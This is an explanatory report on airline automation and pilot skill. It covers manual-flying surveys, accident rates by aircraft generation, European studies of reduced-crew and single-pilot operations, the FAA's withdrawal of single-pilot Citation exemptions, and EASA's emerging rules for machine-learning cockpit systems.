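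The largest gap in manual flying was at high altitude. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots reported recently flying by hand in cruise, and fewer than a fifth of those who answered a question about manual flying training said the training covered cruise. When IATA asked pilots which parts of manual flying they felt less competent in, 1,068 of 3,358 chose handling at high speed and high altitude. The only more common answer was failures affecting the flight controls, which 1,503 chose.

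About 37% of respondents said they had ever been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot. This is weak evidence of automation dependency, because fatigue, gusty wind and heavy traffic are good reasons to leave it on, and respondents gave reasons like these. Others blamed their employers. When IATA asked pilots to rank eight possible causes of declining manual skill, 1,129 ranked airline policy first, more than any other cause.

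Several pilots said their airlines punished deviations detected by flight data monitoring, even where the manuals permitted hand flying. One summarized his colleagues' view as "Better to stay out of trouble and under the radar." A pilot who expects a warning letter for flying ten knots too fast has little reason to turn off the automation that controls speed. IATA recommended that airlines use the data without punishing anyone.

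The survey cannot show whether hand-flying practice was increasing, because IATA had no earlier answers for comparison. Several respondents said that by 2019 they were flying by hand less than they used to.

### What airline managers said in 2025

At a European training conference in late 2025, Sunjoo Advani, president of the consultancy International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airline managers. He had prepared the presentation with Kathy Abbott of the FAA, who led the 1996 review and co-chaired the 2013 one. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines as 22 in its summary and 23 in its main text. If each airline gave one answer, 23 is more likely, because the results include 30% and 17%. These match seven and four airlines out of 23, but no whole number out of 22 rounds to either percentage.

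The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. About 30% said they had limited knowledge of how well their own pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said they did know, but some knew through their safety departments' monitoring, and Advani asked whether this shouldn't be the training department's job. About 17% of all the airlines limited manual flying training to simulators, while every European respondent also used passenger or cargo flights. Most managers favoured practice on such flights but disagreed about whether any of it should be compulsory.

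Respondents commented that many airlines discourage or even prohibit manual flying in regular service. They also described a strong fear among pilots of appearing in flight data monitoring reports, as IATA's pilots had. One wrote that inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. These were individual comments, and Halldale does not report how many of the surveyed airlines prohibited manual flying.

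Advani also described an analysis, separate from the survey, of flight data from one airline outside Europe. After disconnecting the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30% of its pilots began using significant rudder. Airliners seldom need much rudder on a normal approach with all engines working, and Advani considered the technique poor, although the landings were not necessarily recorded as bad. The data are direct evidence of handling on real flights, but they come from a single airline, and without earlier data it is unclear whether its pilots had lost a skill or never learned it.

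In another of his examples, a senior instructor struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, which has no envelope protection. Pilots of fly-by-wire aircraft almost never encounter direct law outside a simulator, so ordinary hand flying would not have prepared the instructor for it.

### Advice from EASA and a call from the union

When EASA revised its bulletin on manual flying on 23 June 2025, it described the same wide range of airline policies as in 2013. The bulletin remained advisory, and EASA said the safety concern did not justify a binding directive.

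In the revision, EASA also took a more cautious position than the FAA. It noted that the FAA's 2022 circular suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight in normal operations, and said airlines should first carefully assess the conditions for it. It encouraged airlines to consider emphasising manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in regular service. An airline could reasonably claim to have followed this advice even if it allowed hand flying only in the simulator.

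EASA again asked airlines to track the effects through flight data monitoring. Airlines need some such check when pilots practise with passengers aboard, but pilots say this monitoring deters them from practising. Airlines could reduce the conflict by looking at trends across all their pilots and excusing small deviations during declared practice.

In the United States, the pilots' union ALPA called for more hand flying. Its first vice president, the Boeing 787 captain Wendy Morse, wanted pilots to "go back to our roots" throughout their careers (Ewing, *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*). ALPA is also campaigning against single-pilot airliners, under the slogan "Safety Starts With Two". The more an airline depends on skilled pilots, the stronger the case for keeping two in the cockpit, so the union has an interest in arguing for hand flying. That does not make the argument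 wrong, and airlines have their own interest in cheaper training and smaller crews.

### Loss of control in the latest figures

The rate of fatal accidents fell by more than a third, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (IATA, 2026). IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025. The only other year it recorded none was 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet.

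ICAO's figures for 2025 look quite different. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* attributes nearly a third of the fatal accidents in ICAO's high-risk categories to loss of control. The two organisations may have classified the same accidents differently. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts accidents that fit no standard category into "Other End State", a category that is growing because so many investigation reports are missing or incomplete. The fatal accidents IATA counted for the year include one in which an aircraft lost height after take-off and hit the sea, which another analyst might well call a loss of control.

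Even an accurate count of zero for one year would mean little by itself, because if such accidents happened at random at an average of two a year, about one year in seven would have none.

A year without loss of control can still include handling errors. In 2020, manual handling was the leading crew error in accidents, according to the chair of IATA's accident classification group. Thomas (2021), in *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, gives its share as 39%. Poor handling also contributes to hard landings and runway accidents, which are much more common than loss of control and usually kill nobody.

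### Accident rates by aircraft generation

The best argument for automation is the safety record of the newest aircraft. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The accident rates below are ten-year averages per million flights. Those for generations 3 and 4 run to 2025, while those for generations 1 and 2 end in about 1981 and 2008.

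| Generation | Technology | Examples | Fatal accidents | Aircraft destroyed or written off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | Comet, Trident, 707 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 727, L-1011, early 747s | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Screens and FMS | 757, 767, 737 MAX | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | A320, A330, 777, 787 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

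Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Generation 4 aircraft now make 59% of all flights and had no such accidents in the last decade. (Air France 447 crashed in 2009, before that period.) This is strong evidence against the view that fading pilot skills have made highly automated airliners dangerous, since these accidents should then be occurring in the aircraft with the most automation.

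But the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from automation, or from which kind. Airbus credits the screens, navigation computers and terrain warnings of generation 3 aircraft with an 87% fall in crashes in which an aircraft under control hit the ground. In Wiener and Curry's terms, a terrain warning automates monitoring rather than control, so its success does not support leaving the autopilot on.

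Newer aircraft also tend to have more reliable engines, so crews have fewer emergencies to handle. Airbus itself attributes part of the long-term improvement to regulation, training and safety culture.

Accident rates differ even more between airlines than between aircraft. In 2025 IATA's members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, and other airlines had 3.09. In an invented example, strong airlines have 0.05 fatal accidents per million flights and weak ones 0.25, in both new and old aircraft. If strong airlines make 90% of the flights in new aircraft and 45% of those in old ones, the new aircraft will have a rate of 0.07 and the old ones 0.16, solely because of which airlines fly them.

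The way Airbus sorts aircraft and accidents also matters:

- The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 but belongs to generation 3, because it lacks fly-by-wire envelope protection. Its two crashes therefore count against the less automated generation, despite the part MCAS played in both.
- Airbus excludes from loss of control any accident caused mainly by a system failure, so one that began with faulty automation may not appear there.
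- Owners are quicker to write off an old aircraft than a new one with the same damage, because it is worth less. This inflates the last column for older generations.
- Air India 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, is missing because investigators had not established the cause. Including it would raise generation 4's fatal rate by only about 0.005.

These rates are based on very few accidents. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years, so a ten-year average of 0.04 represents eight or nine fatal accidents at most. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. In one, a military helicopter and a regional jet collided, and in another, a freighter left the runway and killed two people in a ground vehicle. Envelope protection would probably not have prevented either. Annual totals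 also vary considerably. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reports no fatal accidents in 2023 and four in 2024.

Still, luck and better airlines are unlikely to explain all of a threefold difference that has lasted for years. Envelope protection directly prevents stalls, and the gap is widest in fatal loss-of-control accidents, so the protection probably does save lives. It may also hide weak handling by catching mistakes that would have crashed an older aircraft, and that weakness could become dangerous if a failure removes the protection.

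### Whether the training rules worked

Accident rates are even less useful for judging the American training rule. Airlines had to follow most of it from March 2019. A month before that deadline, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter crashed in Trinity Bay, Texas. According to Thomas, the NTSB found that someone had accidentally activated go-around mode and that the first officer became disoriented and pushed the nose down into a steep dive. The captain did not take over in time. The NTSB also blamed the way the industry selected pilots, so it is uncertain whether the new exercises would have prevented the crash.

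One crash before the deadline and none like it afterwards would not show that the training worked. North American airlines make about 9.5 million flights a year. At an invented but plausible rate of 0.02 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, they would have one roughly every five years. Training that halved the risk would make it one every ten. Detecting that difference would take many decades, and by then airlines would have replaced their fleets, which could also change the accident rate.

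A better study would measure skill instead of crashes, and would vary only the amount of practice. The long-haul and short-haul pilots Haslbeck and Hörmann compared differed in aircraft as well as in practice. The researchers suggested moving crews between the two kinds of flying more often. An airline that did this could compare the same pilots' skills before and after a move.

A randomised trial would provide even stronger evidence. An airline could randomly assign pilots of one aircraft type either to its normal policy or to a set amount of extra hand flying, such as one raw-data approach a week in suitable conditions. Recorded flight data would show how much each pilot practised. Examiners who did not know which group a pilot was in would test everyone in a simulator at the start, after six months and after a year, and the tests would include failures the pilots did not expect. The airline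 would have to promise not to punish small deviations, or the practice group would keep the autopilot on.

If the groups differed by half a standard deviation (a moderate effect), about 64 pilots in each would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more pilots if the airline assigned whole bases to each group instead of individuals, which might be necessary because pilots share a cockpit and copy each other's habits. The trial could also vary the amount of practice to begin to find out how much is enough. Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* proposes a practice programme with mathematical models of how skill fades, which the trial could test.

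The flight data would also show whether the extra practice led to more unstable approaches or hard landings. Even a clear gain in the simulator would not show how many accidents the practice prevents, because that depends on how often the automation fails and leaves pilots to fly without it.

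## 2021 to 2026: fewer pilots and learning systems in the cockpit

Participants in the debate about hand flying assumed that two pilots would be in the cockpit when the automation failed. Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider whether one pilot would be enough for part of a flight, and EASA has run a project on the question since 2021. EASA has also begun to write rules for cockpit systems that learn from data.

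### One pilot in cruise

Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), the nearer proposal, would leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other slept outside the cockpit. Single-pilot operations, a more distant prospect, would have only one pilot from take-off to landing. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any aircraft that is a turbojet or has more than nine passenger seats.

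*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets out the manufacturers' case for eMCO. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that, with further systems, new procedures and extra training, one pilot could manage a quiet stretch of cruise. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest in turn. Manufacturers say eMCO would reduce that number and give pilots more chances to sleep.

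Pilots already spend some time alone at the controls. European guidance lets one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake fully before taking control again. A single-pilot segment under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would last 120 to 150 minutes.

Two pilots could divide ten hours of cruise into four segments of 150 minutes and take turns resting, so one of them would be alone at the controls for most of that time. In the version the researchers tested, the 150 minutes also had to cover waking, recovering and hearing a briefing. If recovery takes 35 minutes and the briefing ten, the resting pilot has 105 minutes to fall asleep and sleep.

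The saving from eMCO is uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training and foresaw no economic benefit, because they assumed that the legal limits on pilots' duty time would stay the same. But eMCO is meant to let two pilots fly for longer by resting on the way, and they acknowledged that savings might appear if regulators relaxed the limits.

### The risk assessment of 2025

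EASA commissioned the assessment from the Dutch and German national aerospace research centres. The researchers first described how a two-pilot crew handles a list of situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure. They then went through the list again for a crew with one pilot asleep, and asked what the second pilot had contributed and what could replace it. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments, one in an A320 simulator on sleep, fatigue and boredom, and one in an A350 simulator on normal flying and failures.

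The researchers assessed whether eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. The manufacturers had not given them details of the planned equipment, so for many situations they could only state what the equipment would have to do.

Pilot incapacitation was the hardest problem. In a simulation published in 1971, pilots took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, and a minute and a half on average. The researchers wanted any replacement for the second pilot to do as well. They found that no single instrument could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but perhaps not reliably through sunglasses or in changing light. Pilots are unlikely to accept wearing electrodes. Software could look for illogical inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

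Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice in 1971. Cabin crew might also not notice that a pilot who was awake was confused, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

Fatigue impairs pilots much more often than sudden illness does. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They were also bored, and their workload was comfortable, which suggests that the danger in an uneventful cruise is having too little to do. So eMCO might leave the resting pilot fresher but the other one more tired, and the study could not establish whether crews would be better rested overall.

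The pilot flying would also have to stay strapped into their seat in case of turbulence. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, less than the two and a half hours that the tested segment lasted.

### Waking the other pilot

If something goes wrong, the lone pilot is supposed to end the segment and call the other pilot back. People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which earlier research found can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers therefore wanted the newly woken pilot to stay away from the controls and from decisions at first.

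Most pilots in the failure experiment found the rule hard to obey, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one waking. The captain would be in the odd position of being responsible for the flight but forbidden to make decisions. Yet captains who ignored the rule might overrate their own alertness, because people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia.

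Air France 447 shows how little time a crew can have to respond to a failure. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and by then the aircraft had stalled, even with two co-pilots at the controls. In an eMCO segment, a single pilot would have had to fly by hand at high altitude, work out what had failed and wake a colleague at the same time. Rutten and colleagues concluded that eMCO would require an autopilot that remained available after a system failure.

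A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can still act for 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

Some results favoured the proposal. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted segment as without one, and planned handovers caused no particular problems. But few pilots took part. The resting pilot had also been awake for less than three minutes but was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, so it did not test a lone pilot's first response. Crews said it was difficult to work as a team again after an interruption.

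### Nobody to check the decision

During one simulated medical emergency, a pilot alone at the controls chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision using FORDEC, a checklist method (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). This was a single error in a small experiment, but a second pilot is there to catch errors of this kind. Software can cross-check predictable tasks, such as whether an altitude matches a clearance. The researchers found nothing that could cross-check every decision, so a pilot flying alone has to check some decisions while still under the misunderstanding that caused the error.

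Workload varied a good deal. A complicated system failure could give the lone pilot a heavy workload, though some pilots coped much better than others. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who expected to get busier and called their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. An airline could teach pilots to do this, but a tired and bored pilot would still have to recognise early that the workload was about to become too much.

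Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that eMCO is dangerous. They did not estimate how many more accidents it would cause, and they could not test equipment they had not seen. But the safety of the smaller crew now has to be demonstrated, whereas in the dispute over the flight engineer, a presidential task force took the lack of a clear difference to mean that the smaller crew was at least as safe.

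### One pilot throughout, and aircraft that land themselves

A companion study by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, considered who or what might replace the second pilot for a whole flight:

- Nobody, as in some small jets today. The researchers rejected this because regulators accept a lower level of safety in small aircraft.
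- Another person aboard, such as a flight attendant trained to land the aircraft. That person would have to be on every flight and keep in practice.
- Automation.
- A pilot on the ground. One who watched a single flight from start to finish would save no labour, and one who watched several might be bored for hours and then overwhelmed. Either would depend on a secure radio link.

American accident data for the 1980s include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases over the same period, and each time the other pilot landed safely. The charter aircraft had nothing that could take over, so these figures support having some replacement for the pilot, but they cannot show whether a machine could fill that role.

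Some small aircraft now carry such a machine, an emergency autoland system that takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot cannot fly. Rutten and colleagues could not establish how it detects this. Related functions start a descent automatically when the cabin loses pressure, or guide the pilot of a single-engine aircraft to an airport within reach after the engine fails.

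When the Trident landed automatically in the 1960s, its crew chose to use the system, set it up and watched it. Emergency autoland has to work when nobody aboard can do any of that, so it also has to choose an airport and navigate there. It also reverses the usual arrangement of authority. A pilot can disconnect a malfunctioning autopilot, but emergency autoland takes control from a pilot it classifies as unfit. Making it activate more readily reduces the risk of a crash with an unconscious pilot at the controls, but increases the risk that it will take control from a healthy one.

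In eMCO, such a system would only have to keep the aircraft steady until the other pilot arrived. With a single pilot, it would have to land the aircraft and react almost at once near the ground. An airliner on approach would descend nearly 1,100 feet in the minute and a half that a colleague took to notice a problem in 1971.

The researchers concluded that an airliner with one pilot must, in practice, be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make any unforeseen decisions. This is an extreme form of Bainbridge's irony of 1983, and the researchers likewise warned of fading manual skills and sudden jumps in workload. They did not rule out single-pilot airliners, but listed problems to solve first.

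### What EASA still plans, and what the unions want

EASA accepted that equivalent safety could not be sufficiently shown "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference". It said it had expected this result, since it had already made clear that cockpits would have to change. Gilbert reported the outcome as a pause in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, and EASA has not ruled out returning to the idea.

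EASA's rulemaking now concentrates on what it calls a "smart cockpit", with functions that reduce workload and monitor pilots' performance and alertness. Airlines would use this equipment with two pilots first, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if the equipment proved its worth. The study's immediate effect is therefore likely to be more automation in two-pilot cockpits.

Unions oppose both proposals outright. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for ICAO's assembly in August 2025, the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argued that eMCO solves no safety problem and exists to cut labour costs. They also argued that new pilots learn much of the job by sitting beside experienced ones and would have less time to do so if one of the two was asleep, a point the risk assessment had largely passed over.

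The federations, which represent people whose jobs are at stake, claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers found that current technology could not replace the second pilot. But the federations told ICAO that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety, which no study of present cockpits could establish. They had better grounds for doubting that eMCO would save money, at least under the present duty limits.

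On 6 December 2026 the ITF joined the pilots' "Safety Starts with 2" campaign, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff and engineers, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The ITF said it wanted AI and automation to support a two-pilot crew.

### The FAA withdraws an exemption for older Citations

In September 2026 the FAA again required a second pilot in some older Cessna Citations. These are small business jets, so the decision did not affect airline crews. Some early Citations met the design standards for small aircraft, and one pilot may fly them if they have certain equipment. Others met the standards for transport aircraft and require two pilots, but since 1984 the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly them.

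The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended these exemptions for the Citation I, II, S/II, V, Ultra, Bravo, Encore and Encore+, and for a Navy version of the Citation II. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, put the number of affected aircraft at roughly 1,250. The FAA gave three main reasons.

The first was cheating and carelessness. Training companies held the exemptions and endorsed pilots to fly alone. In a review that began in 2024, the FAA found incomplete records, flight training in the wrong kind of device, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended.

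It also objected to the arrangement itself, because a training company had no further dealings with a pilot after the course. If the company lost its exemption, the pilot might never find out and might keep flying alone illegally.

The third ground was that, over 18 years, the exempted jets flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. This comparison is weak because the FAA counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown. If the exempted jets flew twice as many hours a year as the others, they would appear twice as dangerous even if both groups had the same accident rate per hour. If they flew fewer hours than the others, the true gap would be wider than the FAA found. The FAA also had to make assumptions about how many pilots had been aboard.

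The comparison also does not measure the value of a second pilot, because every aircraft in it had only one pilot. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the higher rate as relative to two-pilot flying, but that is not the comparison in the notice.

The FAA also cited two fatal crashes. A Citation with one pilot crashed near San Diego in May 2025, killing six people aboard. The FAA found that the pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. In December 2025, another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven, while its pilot was flying without a qualified co-pilot. Investigators had not determined the cause of either crash when the FAA acted.

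Business aviation groups objected to the lack of warning. The FAA put the notice on public display on a Friday and published it the following Monday, and the change took effect almost at once. Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' and pilots' association, filed freedom of information requests for the accident data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). The groups then asked for a 90-day delay and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). In October Bedford agreed to keep talking and showed interest in a suggestion that owners could qualify to fly single-pilot by having their aircraft modified and approved for it.

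This was a narrow reversal on crew size. The FAA resumed enforcing the crew that these particular jets had always required, largely because it no longer trusted the training meant to make up for the missing pilot. It left the aircraft's automatic systems unchanged, and one pilot may still fly the many newer Citations designed and approved for single-pilot operation.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

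Engineers write the rules that a conventional autopilot follows. A machine-learning program instead adjusts itself to fit large numbers of examples, so nobody specifies its behaviour line by line. EASA is preparing rules for such systems and grades them mainly by what people still have to do. The descriptions below are shortened from those EASA gave ICAO in 2026. The examples, in which a passenger falls ill over the ocean, are invented.

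| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts weather reports in the background |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Ranks the nearest airports; the pilot chooses |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Enters the new route and starts the turn; the pilot can stop it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Diverts and lands on its own |

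The levels describe the role a person is meant to have but do not guarantee that the person can fill it. Level 2 relies on oversight, and the crews of Eastern 401 and Turkish 1951 failed to oversee much simpler machines. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the rules will classify systems by their "level of authority", and that the amount of proof a developer must supply will also depend on how a failure would affect safety.

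None of this was in force by the autumn of 2026. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly to comply with the European Union's AI Act. EASA describes the proposal as a general set of specifications for trustworthy AI, which the agency could later extend across aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not level 3 systems. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular fields, such as flight operations.

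Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers it for the first time, including operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

The ten AI systems that EASA displayed at a conference in Cologne in September, chosen from 50 entries, were more modest. One of them, FOR-DEC AI from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and see what is uncertain. It supports much the same method that the two pilots in the eMCO experiment used to correct the wrong choice of airport. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. That would make it a level 1 system, although a tired pilot alone in a cockpit might well accept whichever option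 it ranked first. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation and pilot assistance as the first aims.

Eding Yi, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that certifying such machines will not be enough. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Yi observes that aviation has long assumed that people make the important decisions and machines help carry them out. On an airliner, the captain is responsible when an automated decision causes harm, but air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft without a pilot aboard who makes or supervises every decision. Yi asks what gives such an aircraft the authority to change its route if conditions change in mid-air and it works out a better one. Yi wants rules that define this authority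 in advance and settle who is responsible if the aircraft's decisions cause harm.
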